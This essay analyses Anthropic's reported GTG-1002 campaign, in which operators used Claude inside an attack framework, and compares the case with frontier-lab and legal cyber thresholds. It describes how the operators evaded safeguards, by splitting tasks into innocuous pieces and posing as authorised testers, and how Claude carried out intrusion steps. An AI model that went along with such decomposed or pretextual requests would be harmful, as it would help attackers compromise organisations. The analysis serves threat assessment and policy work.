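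Her more substantial objection is that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiency. This is partly plausible, since an ordinary script can try a list of passwords on a list of machines. But a script would struggle to read an unfamiliar database and pick out the records a spy would want, which Anthropic says Claude did. Outsiders can't measure how much Claude's ability to do this added without the group's framework or the records of its use.

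### Corroboration since November 2025

No one is known to have independently confirmed the campaign. Bell's column listed five things that would strengthen the account: indicators that researchers could analyse, statements from affected organisations, support from a government agency, validation by outside researchers, and more detail on how Anthropic detected and handled the attacks. Graham's testimony provided a fair amount of that detail. Anthropic shared the indicators only in private.

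Bell warned at the time that victims might need to finish their own investigations and that governments coordinate before they accuse anyone. That explained the silence well for the first few weeks but explains it less well nearly a year later, although victims of espionage often have good reasons never to speak publicly.

Congress paid a lot of attention to the case but added no evidence. In its letter to Anthropic, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) attributed its summary of the campaign to "Anthropic's November 2025 report". At the hearing, the members who questioned Graham accepted his account, and some went beyond it. Representative Josh Brecheen spoke of attacks with "little to no human interaction", but Graham had written in his statement that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several decision points. Representative Seth Magaziner called it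 an attack on American organisations, although Graham had described the targets only as foreign governments and global companies.

Outside Congress, Rob T. Lee also presented the campaign as established fact in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, and said it had about 30 "US targets". Accounts of the campaign appear in many places, sometimes with extra details, but they all trace back to one company.

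The June 2026 analysis by Guru and colleagues has the same limitation. Anthropic staff first summarized the activity of each of the 832 banned accounts, then extracted 13,873 actions from those summaries and matched them to ATT&CK. This made GTG-1002 easier to compare with other cases of misuse, but it did not test whether the original reading of the group's activity was right, because the same company had written the summaries. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), some of the results also appeared in Verizon's annual report on data breaches, but they were still Anthropic's results. Outside researchers have found other groups using AI in their attacks, which makes a campaign of this kind more plausible but does not confirm this one.

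### The doubts that bear on the hazard

How dangerous the model was hardly depends on which government was behind the campaign. Claude's abilities would have been the same if the operators had worked for another state or a criminal gang. The operators' own skill does matter for uplift, but "state-sponsored" is only a rough guide to that skill. Anthropic's motives are a reason to check its claims carefully, but they don't otherwise affect the hazard.

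The evidence supports saying that Claude carried out most of the hands-on steps once an operator had entered a target. It doesn't establish whether Claude's share was closer to 60 or 90 per cent, or whether Claude or the framework decided what to do next. For a trigger that depends on a model completing a whole operation, the second gap is much more serious than the first.

Anthropic ought to have firmer evidence on how often people stepped in, because an operator who types an approval to Claude leaves a record. One who reads the findings and says nothing may not. Still, Anthropic's published figure is only "perhaps" four to six decisions, and a count would be weak evidence of how much those decisions mattered. It would be more useful to know how often operators rejected or changed what Claude proposed. Klein's examples show that operators sometimes questioned Claude's claims, but not how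 often.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the defences of the organisations that the group broke into, none of which has been named. Anthropic calls some of them high-value targets, but a valuable organisation can be badly protected. Card, quoted in The Stack, complained that most organisations can't enforce decent passwords or repair servers they know to be vulnerable, and that attackers already wreck them with simple scripts. The only flaw Anthropic identifies by type is server-side request forgery, a common flaw that lets an attacker trick a server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf. Anthropic doesn't say which organisation had it. Bell observed that the low success rate could mean either that the defences worked well or that the AI-driven approach had serious limits. Anthropic's published material neither shows nor rules out that Claude got into a hardened target.

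## How the work was divided between model, framework and people

Anthropic published far more about who did what in these attacks than about the defences they met, but it never defined what Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of. In its shorter post, Anthropic applied the figure to "the campaign". Others have described it differently. The House Committee on Homeland Security applied it to the "tactical workload" in its letter, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, applies it to the "effort involved in an intrusion".

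These wordings aren't interchangeable, because the same campaign would give a different percentage depending on whether one counted actions, human effort, elapsed time or decisions.

### What the 80 to 90 per cent could be counting

Actions are the easiest to count, because Claude's records consist of them. But a raw count would give Claude a much larger share than Anthropic did. At the campaign's peak Claude made thousands of requests. If an operator typed ten messages for every 2,000 requests, the operators' share would be about half of one per cent. Anthropic put their share at 10 to 20 per cent, so it must have grouped the requests into larger units. Graham's written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security suggests that it did, since he described the human share as the tasks in which operators reviewed Claude's output and directed the models.

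The full report's two worked examples show how such a count might come out. In the exploitation example, Anthropic lists 14 steps for Claude and two for the operator, who reviews the findings and approves the attack, so Claude's share is about 88 per cent. In the database example, Claude has nine steps and the operator two, so Claude's share is 82 per cent. Both results fall inside the published range, but Anthropic doesn't say that it counted this way, so the match may be a coincidence. Anthropic also groups the 14 steps under five headings, and counting those headings instead of the steps would reduce Claude's share to 71 per cent.

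An average over all the tasks in the campaign is also a poor guide to the handful of attacks that succeeded, which matter most for judging the hazard. Most of the attacks failed, and a failed attack probably never reached the point where an operator had to decide about stolen passwords or data.

Human effort is a different quantity, which compares the labour people put in with what the same attacks would have needed without the model. Graham estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of a team of ten, and Klein gave CyberScoop a similar figure. If one person did what used to take ten, Claude replaced 90 per cent of the labour, the top of Anthropic's range. At 80 per cent, one person would have done the work of only five. Graham gave the percentage straight after the team estimate and introduced it with "for example", so the two figures may express the same judgement and shouldn't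 count as independent support for each other.

It is also unclear how to count the labour of building the framework. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Vera needs 60 hours to break into a company by hand. She spends 300 hours building a framework, after which each attack takes her one hour of supervision. Attacking 30 companies then takes her 330 hours instead of 1,800, a saving of 82 per cent, or 98 per cent if the construction time isn't counted. Attacking only five takes her 305 hours instead of 300. Anthropic hasn't said how many hours GTG-1002 spent building its framework.

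The effort figure also lacks a baseline. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cybersecurity agency, wrote after the announcement that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had truly sped up and which ones standard tools could have done. An effort figure needs that information because even a port scanner from the 1990s saves a great deal of labour, and that saving shouldn't be credited to Claude.

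Anthropic's post estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per attack. Nobody has published a count of Claude's decisions, such as which stolen password to try on which server, so the human share can't be calculated. Counting decisions would also give equal weight to choosing a victim and choosing a scanning tool. As a rough comparison, Anthropic's research on ordinary Claude Code sessions found that people typically make most of the planning decisions, about what to do, and Claude makes most of the execution decisions, about how to do it. GTG-1002 divided its work in much the same way, but more unusually, Claude also did some of the planning. Inside a network, it identified the valuable systems and chose where to go next.

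The published evidence that Claude did a large share of the work is strongest when work is measured by the number of actions. The only figure for its share of the effort is rough and untested, and there is no figure for its share of the decisions.

### The time in Anthropic's two examples

Clock time is the one measure outsiders can calculate themselves, but only from the durations in Anthropic's two examples.

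If Claude works on a task for *m* minutes and the operator for *h* minutes, the operator's share of the time is *h* / (*m* + *h*). Because the operator can review other tasks while Claude works, one person could keep at most (*m* + *h*) / *h* such tasks running. With 60 minutes of Claude's time and ten of the operator's, the limit is seven tasks.

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share | Tasks one operator could run |
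|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation, most human time | 60 min | 10 min | 14% | 7 |
| Exploitation, middle values | 150 min | 6 min | 4% | 26 |
| Exploitation, least human time | 240 min | 2 min | 0.8% | 121 |
| Database, most human time | 120 min | 20 min | 14% | 7 |
| Database, middle values | 240 min | 12.5 min | 5% | 20 |
| Database, least human time | 360 min | 5 min | 1.4% | 73 |

At the middle values, two operators could have supervised work against all 30 targets at once. This figure doesn't measure how many people Claude replaced, because a task that takes Claude an hour might take a person a day or five minutes.

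The calculation assumes that the operator switches instantly between tasks and that no finished task waits for review. In practice, reports would sometimes arrive together. They would also arrive at night, and Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Anthropic also gives the times only as examples, and doesn't say how typical they are or whether they come from single attacks or several.

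The most serious omission is Claude's errors. Anthropic says the operators needed "careful validation of all claimed results", but nobody can carefully validate four hours of work in two minutes. Either the operators checked less than that phrase implies or the examples leave out the checking. Because the examples include so few human minutes, adding time for checking would make a large difference. A hypothetical 30 minutes of checking in the middle case of the database example would cut the number of tasks one operator can run from 20 to fewer than seven.

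Anthropic could probably give more than two examples. In its research on agent autonomy, it says it can link Claude Code requests across sessions, measure how long Claude works before it stops, and study what triggers an interruption. GTG-1002 spread its work over many accounts, which makes linking harder, but Anthropic evidently managed some of it during its ten-day investigation. A distribution of run lengths, with the reason for each stop, would be more useful than the headline percentage.

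Ars Technica questioned the value of taking people out of the process when so few attacks succeed, and the time figures help answer this. If an operator spent two to ten minutes approving exploitation at each of 30 targets and four attacks succeeded, each success took between 15 and 75 minutes of approvals. The total human time was higher, because this leaves out the framework, the checking and the later stages. Still, a group that spends so little time on each failure can tolerate many of them. Ars Technica also asked whether more traditional methods, with more human involvement, would have succeeded more often, but no one could determine that from records of this campaign.

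### Who linked the stages

Every measure so far splits the work between Claude and people and leaves out the software that connected them. According to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Claude Code alone cannot conduct autonomous cyber operations, and GTG-1002 overcame this with its own scaffolding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the usual failures of agents in long attacks up to that time: they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the operation's state, and failed to recover from simple errors without a person's help. GTG-1002's framework kept track of the operation for Claude, and the group's operators helped with the errors.

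In the break-in at Marlow Pumps, linking one stage to the next means recording the administrator's password, marking the work on the portal as finished, turning "use the password" into a list of logins to try, and recognising that the engineering file server is the one worth searching. In Anthropic's account, the framework's "orchestration logic" did the first two of these jobs and Claude did the other two. Claude also wrote its own files on each attack, so it shared the record-keeping with the framework.

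Anthropic's wording blurs this division. The company says the framework used Claude "as an orchestration system", but a paragraph later it describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system that did the sequencing. The House committee, which relied on Anthropic's report, called Claude both an orchestrator and an execution engine.

The accounts also differ on who broke the attacks into pieces. In the full report, Claude did. In the shorter post and in Graham's answer to Representative Magaziner, the attackers did, so that each piece would look harmless. Both accounts could be right if people designed the types of tasks in advance and Claude filled in the details for each target.

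In its vaguest and most important passage, Anthropic writes that the framework moved through the phases by "adapting subsequent requests based on discovered information". An ordinary program could do that by copying the address of a newly found server into an instruction somebody wrote months earlier. Or one instance of Claude could have read the results and written a new plan. If Vera's program contains the rule "try every password you find on every machine", Vera connected the password to the file server when she wrote the rule, whereas the agent made that connection if it thought of trying the password there.

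*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper on the gap between automation and autonomy in hacking tools, makes this point against XBOW, a company that advertised its AI penetration tester as fully autonomous. People at XBOW wrote the system's instructions, built its attack tools and guided its decision logic, so their judgement shaped what it did even when nobody was supervising it. Taken too far, this argument would mean that no system is autonomous, since every automatic system has a designer. The hazard depends more on whether someone who obtained the finished system would still need the designer's skill to use it.

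A few sample prompts from the campaign would settle much of this. If they already contained the next step, the framework was linking the steps together, and if they asked Claude what to do next, the model was. *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, an analysis in the online national security law journal Just Security, reports that some experts thought Anthropic could have shared such prompts.

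### Four kinds of human work

The people in the campaign chose targets, approved stages of the operation, corrected false results and did skilled technical work. Each human act that Anthropic or its staff reported fits one of these categories, though one or two don't fit neatly.

| What people did | Kind of work | When |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a target; told Claude to search a technology company's databases | Choosing the target | At the start of an attack or a job |
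| Reviewed the reconnaissance; approved exploitation | Permitting a stage | Once or twice per attack |
| Authorised the use of stolen passwords or access to sensitive systems | Permitting a stage | After a successful break-in |
| Decided which data to take and keep | Permitting a stage, though it is also a choice of target | At the end |
| Checked claimed results; questioned Claude or sent it back to work | Correcting false results | Throughout |
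| Built the framework and the servers for its tools | Skilled work | Mostly in advance |
| Invented the cover story; hid the traffic and spread the work over accounts | Skilled work | Mostly in advance |

For each kind of human work, the useful test is whether the operation would have stopped without it or the group merely preferred that people do it.

People chose the targets because the aims of the campaign were theirs, which is not evidence of a limit in the model. An attack needs a target, but supplying one can take very little human input. Someone could have pasted in a list of 30 names, or given Claude a general brief and let it find the names. Just Security points out that many Chinese state-affiliated hacking groups work like businesses, attacking widely and selling what they steal. A group like that has less reason to choose each victim with care.

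The role of human permission is harder to judge. Graham told the committee that the models "still requested approval" at the main decisions, but he was describing how the system behaved as the group had set it up. The pauses could have come from a setting in Claude Code, a rule in the framework or the cover story. A genuine security tester asks the client before breaking in, and an agent told that it was doing authorised testing might do the same. None of these explanations implies that the next stage would have failed without the pause. In the exploitation example, Claude had already confirmed that its attack worked, so the approval added little technically.

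The group's working hours are slight evidence that Claude depended on its operators more than the examples suggest. Graham said the operators' activity followed the Chinese workday, lunch breaks included. If Claude really worked alone for up to six hours at a stretch, its requests should have carried on through lunch and into the evening. The evidence holds only if Graham was describing total traffic. The operators' own messages would be expected to follow their workday even if Claude was working alone, and Anthropic hasn't explained which it looked at.

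Correcting Claude's mistakes is the part of the operation most likely to have needed people. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack at which a person checks Claude's output or sends it back to work. Suppose there are four such steps, false reports are independent of one another, and any uncaught false report ruins the attack. If one report in fifty is false, 92 per cent of attacks would succeed without anyone checking. If one in three is false, only 20 per cent would. The last assumption is too harsh, because mistaking a public document for a secret wastes time without ruining the attack. But the result depends heavily on the campaign's error rate, which Anthropic hasn't published and which could fall outside this range.

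The skilled work that went into the framework was necessary for a campaign of this kind, but most of it did not have to be repeated for each target. Others can do such work too. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University built a similar framework around ChatGPT and used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. It is unclear how much skill the daily supervision took. Clicking a button takes none, but recognising that a finding is wrong may take a lot. Anthropic's research on ordinary Claude Code sessions found that the more expertise people bring, the more work Claude does per instruction. If the same is true of hacking, Claude's large share of the work is compatible with very able operators and may even be a sign of them.

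### Why the false findings make it hard to tell

These categories are harder to separate in the records than in principle, because a single moment of review could serve two of them. In both of Anthropic's examples, the operator reviews Claude's findings and then approves the next step. Klein gave The Wall Street Journal four examples of what operators typed, which Technology Magazine (2026) repeats. "Yes, continue" is permission. "Thank you for this information" contributes nothing. Asking Claude whether it is sure is a correction. "Don't continue" could be a refusal of permission or a correction, depending on whether the operator thought the target too risky or the finding false.

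Because Claude is known to make things up, an operator's "Yes, continue" is ambiguous. The operator might have typed it after glancing at Claude's summary or after spending half an hour testing a claimed password in another window, and Anthropic's records would contain the same message either way. If operators did much of this unrecorded checking, it helped the attacks succeed, and Claude's share of the work in the successful ones was smaller than it appears. If they did little of it, Claude's errors can't have been as disabling as Anthropic suggests.

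An experiment could show whether the group kept its approvals by preference or because the operators supplied judgement that Claude lacked. Anthropic knows how the framework behaved and could rebuild something like it on a test network, first with skilled operators at the approval points and then with a program that approves every request. If the success rate held up with the program, the approvals were a preference, but if it collapsed, the operators' judgement was needed, however few minutes it took them. Anthropic does not mention such a test in its accounts of the campaign.

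## What the triggers say, clause by clause

Whether GTG-1002 needed human approvals or only preferred them matters most for triggers based on what a model can do without people. Not all triggers are, and OpenAI has worded its own in several ways since 2025.

### OpenAI's High level

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the High cyber level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations including by" automating either end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

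To reach High, a model must remove bottlenecks. "Including by" introduces examples of how it might do so, so automating a whole operation is one way to qualify but isn't required. A model could also qualify in a way OpenAI didn't list, such as by letting one person supervise intrusions that used to take a team. Even if the list were complete, its items are joined by "or", so a model that finds and exploits useful flaws would qualify without stealing a password or moving through a network.

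OpenAI's broader reasoning supports the wider reading. When it decides which kinds of danger to track, it asks whether the same harm was already possible with older tools, such as those available in 2021, at the same scale, for the same cost and by the same attacker. That test doesn't decide whether a given model is High, but under it a cheaper or larger version of a familiar attack can count as a new danger. OpenAI also describes the risk at the High level as an increase in the volume of existing attacks, so a model can be High without inventing new ones. The narrower reading has some support too, because "bottleneck" is so broad that a port scanner removes one, and OpenAI wants thresholds it can measure. Evaluators will probably test for the two listed kinds of automation, since removing bottlenecks in general is hard to test for.

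OpenAI doesn't mention people in the High wording. "Automating" is compatible with some human involvement, but "end-to-end" suggests there is little room for it. If OpenAI had wanted to exclude human help altogether, though, it could have written "without human intervention", as it did for its Critical level. It also describes its thresholds in general as things an AI system might "help someone do" or do alone.

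OpenAI doesn't define "reasonably hardened", and the phrase applies only to whole operations. Marlow Pumps would not count as reasonably hardened on any sensible reading, so Vera's break-in would be weak evidence of that kind of automation, even if her agent had done everything alone. The flaws in the other example have to be "operationally relevant", which presumably means useful in a real attack.

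OpenAI tries to measure the full capability an attacker could extract from a model, so it tests models at their highest settings, in versions that almost never refuse, and with the best scaffolds available. It treats the result as a lower bound because better scaffolds may appear later. So even if GTG-1002's framework did some of the sequencing that Claude could not do, that kind of help would not by itself keep a model below High.

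### OpenAI's other versions of High

In December 2025, a month after Anthropic's report, OpenAI defined High in a post on cyber resilience. Models at that level could develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or could "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations" aimed at real-world effects.

The exploit clause is stricter than the framework because it requires a zero-day. An attack on a well-known flaw that thousands of companies have not repaired could be highly relevant to an operation, but it would not count. The intrusion clause is looser in one way, because "assist" replaces "automating end-to-end", so a model that helps people through an intrusion could qualify. It is also narrower, because the intrusion has to be complex and stealthy. Vera's agent assisted her, but few people would call the theft from Marlow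 complex.

The post doesn't amend the framework, so the April wording still applies. But the paraphrase is good evidence of how OpenAI understood the High level shortly before February 2026, when it first treated a released model as High in cyber. Evidently the company did not think a model had to work alone to reach that level.

OpenAI reworded the High level again on 28 May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new laws in California and the European Union. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the older one "the foundation" of its approach. The new framework sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers. Tier 2 repeats the High wording almost exactly, but adds a clause before it saying that the model provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing the bottlenecks. That makes uplift the unit of hazard and specifies who must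 receive it. On a literal reading, help for a large intelligence service wouldn't count, though a model that can give a small organisation this much uplift can presumably help a large one too.

Tier 1 is the lowest tier, but it is broad. It includes models that give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" by known methods. One of OpenAI's examples is a coordinated campaign affecting multiple organisations, so a long list of victims is not enough to put a model in Tier 2. OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 include automating existing attacks on a larger scale, showing technical novelty in finding and exploiting flaws, and running long stealthy campaigns or short aggressive ones. OpenAI joins some of these with "and", which could mean that a model must show all of them. But the tier's description does not require novelty, so it is more natural to treat them as illustrations.

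The two documents also differ sharply on how bad the harm has to be. The newer one sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The dollar threshold is at least 200 times lower than the older framework's definition of severe harm. Thirty thefts of $50 million each add up to $1.5 billion, but they might not meet the threshold because they might count as thirty incidents.

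### OpenAI's Critical level

A model can reach Critical by meeting either of two conditions, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that one is enough.

The zero-day condition covers a "tool-augmented model" that can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and develop working exploits of all severity levels for them, without human intervention. This is a component skill at an extremely high level. It corresponds to stages 2 and 3 of Vera's break-in, finding and exploiting the flaw, but against much harder targets than Marlow's portal. The model does not have to steal a password or take any data, so even OpenAI's highest cyber level doesn't require a whole operation.

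The strategy condition limits what a person may contribute. The model must "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal". If Vera tells her agent to get the valve drawings and goes home, she has supplied only a goal. If she stays and approves the attack on the portal, the case is less clear, because OpenAI does not say whether an approval counts as more than a goal.

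The word "novel" narrows this condition considerably. OpenAI's examples of novel operations use new zero-days or new methods of command-and-control, the channel through which an intruder directs captured machines. More generally, it reserves Critical for a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". An agent that broke into a bank entirely by itself with free, well-known tools might therefore not meet the condition. But OpenAI gives new zero-days and command-and-control methods only as examples, and a new way of combining old tools could arguably count as a novel strategy.

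OpenAI at first did not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and by 1 September 2026 it had decided that the model met the threshold. The evidence it described included two zero-days that Astra found and used while attacking V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra also built a chain of exploits that escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

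All of this evidence concerns the zero-day condition, and none of it describes a model working its way through a company's network. So the first time OpenAI declared a model Critical in cyber, its published case rested on a component skill. The published examples, a browser and an operating system, are also not clearly "many" critical systems, though OpenAI may have had more evidence than it described.

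OpenAI also loosened the human clause when it explained the decision. It wrote that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step", and repeated the phrase two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026), when it released the model. A model that needed guidance on half the steps would fit that description but not the original "without human intervention". The assessments of the browser and the operating system were "expert-led", and OpenAI does not say how much the experts helped. The difference in wording matters a lot if they steered the model past dead ends, but hardly matters if they only set up the target and judged the results.

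In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI repeated its plan to revise the framework, but it has so far kept the same levels. It was still using them in early November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, which reported that the new model was rated Critical, up from High for its predecessor.

### Long-range Autonomy

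A separate part of OpenAI's framework covers Long-range Autonomy, defined as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient to realise a High threat such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". This includes deceiving people when the attack requires it.

This is the framework's clearest description of a model working alone, but it has no threshold. OpenAI lists it as a Research Category, meaning a capability it studies but doesn't yet consider ready for full tracking. An earlier version of the framework tracked a category called Model Autonomy, which OpenAI split up in April 2025, judging that its account of how long-range autonomy could cause severe harm was not mature enough. For now, once a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI must document its safeguards against misalignment, which means the model pursuing aims its developers did not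 intend. This requirement addresses a model that attacks on its own initiative more than a hacker who gives it orders.

The category also helps show that a model can be High in cyber and still depend on someone to direct it. If a model could reach High only by running operations without human direction, OpenAI would have little reason to define the undirected version separately. OpenAI also treats autonomy as separate when it describes the risks at High, where it warns of what could happen if a model had long-range autonomy as well.

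### Google's change from autonomy to uplift

Google no longer uses a full-operation trigger. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had two cyber levels. A model reached the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security, and the enablement level if it could let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, for example on critical national infrastructure. GTG-1002's attacks were closer to the opposite of what the autonomy level described, because they aimed at valuable targets and involved people at the main steps.

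The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had a cyber level for autonomy and another for assistance, which covered models that cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. In September 2025, about a week after Anthropic detected the campaign, Google DeepMind published a third version, which dropped the autonomy level and had a single cyber level based on uplift. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published in April 2026, keeps that wording. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the uplift against a world without generative AI.

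Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, added up over all the attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten groups a year are able to attack a power grid and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × $10 billion, or $1 billion a year. If a model lets 30 groups try and doubles each group's chance of success, the expected harm rises to 30 × 0.02 × $10 billion, or $6 billion a year, an increase of $5 billion. The calculation is the same whether the model did 20 per cent of the work or all of it.

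This wording is weak because nobody can apply it without estimates of who would attack and how often they would succeed. Google also gives no figure for "severe", so two careful evaluators could agree on the $5 billion and still disagree about whether the model had reached the level.

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to catch significant harm that falls short of severe. Google set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the risk that a model undermines human control. It set none for cyber, so no tracked level covers a model that makes moderately damaging intrusions much easier, although Google may add others later. For cyber, the main change was that Google recommended stronger protection against theft of the model by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It decided against a still higher standard, partly because defenders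 can automate too.

After a model reaches the level, Google judges whether its safeguards are good enough for release. It may consider how often related misuse has occurred, how severe it was, and whether other companies already offer a model as capable with weaker protections. A campaign like GTG-1002's could affect that decision even if it provided little evidence about whether the threshold had been reached.

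### Meta and Anthropic

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 has the most concrete target standard of the company texts. One of the catastrophic outcomes it lists is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice, such as one that is fully patched and requires multi-factor authentication. The Marlow portal would fail that standard at once. An evaluator could build a network that meets it, which would be much harder with a standard like "reasonably hardened".

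Meta describes the harm as a whole operation but grades a model by how much it contributes, not only by whether it can do this alone. At the critical level, the model must uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario, in a way that Meta cannot make safe, and Meta then stops development. At the high level, the model gives significant uplift towards the scenario without enabling it, and Meta does not release it. The word "uniquely" narrows the critical level, because a model that does what a rival's model already does would not qualify. The outcome itself still has to be automated, so it is unclear how Meta would treat an attack in which people approved each stage.

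Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no formal cyber threshold. The version in force during the campaign listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate further, but named no level at which stronger safeguards became compulsory. Its description covered models that significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, which would include both uplift and autonomy. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release, and consider limiting access to the strongest abilities.

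Its defences against cyber misuse, which include published tests of cyber skills, classifiers and account bans, do not depend on such a level. The company can therefore respond to a campaign without first deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but outsiders cannot hold it to one.

### California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and defines that term, but lets the companies choose their own capability thresholds. The definition begins with the severity bar that OpenAI adapted for its tiers: a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

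The law also limits which kinds of incident count. For weapons such as biological agents, expert-level assistance is enough, so the unit is uplift. For cyberattacks, the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight", intervention or supervision. A cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage therefore does not count as a catastrophic risk if a person played a meaningful part in directing the model.

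The word "meaningful" keeps the clause from being too easy to escape, since approvals that Vera gave without reading anything would hardly count. To apply the clause to GTG-1002, a lawyer would need the same missing evidence about the operators' approvals that an evaluator needs. "Oversight" could also mean the power to stop an attack, whether or not anyone uses it. An inattentive operator with a working stop button might then be enough to take an attack outside the definition.

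The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act, has no such clause for cyber. It names cyber offence as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI describes that risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems, by lowering barriers for malicious actors or increasing the impact of their operations. Examples are automated discovery of flaws, writing exploits and scaling up attacks. Lowering barriers and increasing impact are both forms of uplift, and people can direct every stage of an attack. A company subject to both jurisdictions can't use the Californian wording alone. OpenAI based its cyber tiers on the broader European idea and took its severity figures from California.

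### The triggers side by side

| Text | Unit of hazard | Human involvement | Target standard | Severity bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Removed bottlenecks; a whole operation and a component skill are examples | Not mentioned | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, paraphrase of High (December 2025) | Component skill, or uplift | Model may "assist" people | "Well-defended" for exploits | None given |
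| OpenAI, Tier 2 (2026) | Uplift to small organisations | Implied, since the model helps people | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in one incident |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Component skill, or whole operation | No intervention, or only a high-level goal | "Hardened", and many critical systems for zero-days | As for High |
| OpenAI, Long-range Autonomy (2025; no threshold) | Whole operation | No human direction | None given | Enough to realise a High threat |
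| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 (2026) | Uplift | Not mentioned | None given | "Severe", with no figure |
| Meta, end-to-end compromise (2025) | Whole operation, graded by the model's contribution | Outcome must be automated | Corporate network with best-practice protection | Catastrophic, with no figure |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No formal cyber threshold | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
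| California, SB 53 (2025) | A cyberattack the model carries out | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | None given | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in one incident |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Uplift | Not mentioned | None required; critical systems are included | "Large-scale", with no figure |

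## Whether the campaign meets the triggers

No company's trigger formally applied to the campaign. OpenAI, Google and Meta apply their frameworks to their own models, and GTG-1002 used a model from Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold. Applying OpenAI's High level to the campaign is therefore a test of the level's wording: whether these attacks would have shown that Claude was High if it had been an OpenAI model.

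OpenAI's framework allows for such evidence, since OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks. But an attack shows only the minimum a model can do, so a campaign that falls short of a trigger's wording doesn't show that the model would also fall short.

### A whole operation

Human operators chose the targets at the start of the attack chain and approved what to take at the end.

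The fact that people chose the targets shouldn't count against the model, because people also choose them in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report for a coding model released five days after Anthropic's announcement, describes a test called the Cyber Range. Evaluators provide the network and an abstract objective, and the model has to plan an attack, exploit the weaknesses it finds and chain them together. OpenAI calls this a "fully end-to-end" operation. GTG-1002's operators gave Claude about as much to start with.

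It is harder to tell whether the operator's final approval came before or after the data left the victim's network. In the database example, Anthropic lists Claude downloading the complete results "to local system" before the operator approves the final exfiltration targets, but doesn't specify whether that system was the group's own machine or one inside the victim's network. If it was the group's own, the data had already left and the operator was only choosing what to keep. If it was inside the victim's network, the data left only after the operator's approval.

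Anthropic also takes its examples from separate phases and doesn't say whether they involve the same victim, so outsiders can't follow Claude through one complete intrusion. But its summary describes Claude finding flaws, exploiting them, then moving through networks and taking data, so Claude's work probably covered the whole chain at least once.

### Approvals and mistakes

OpenAI doesn't specify how much human involvement "automating" allows, a question its outside testers have had to deal with in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports results from Irregular, a security company that ran the model with approvals switched off. When the agent stopped before solving a challenge, often because it asked for hints or gave up, Irregular used a command to make it resume. Irregular counted a run as successful if the agent retrieved a hidden flag, so a restart didn't disqualify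 a run.

An operator who types "Yes, continue" contributes no more than that command does, so by this standard plain permission doesn't stop an operation from being automated. A correction such as "are you sure?" is different because a script could ask Claude that after every report, but it wouldn't know which answers to distrust.

Claude's mistakes are a bigger problem. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that a consistent pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", was incompatible with the scaled operations that define High. Claude frequently overstated its findings, so it fails on a literal reading. But OpenAI was no longer applying those words literally in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High although the model succeeded in only about 90 per cent of attempts on the benchmark that OpenAI uses to measure consistency. The model's predecessor, which OpenAI had judged not consistent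 enough, succeeded in 87 per cent.

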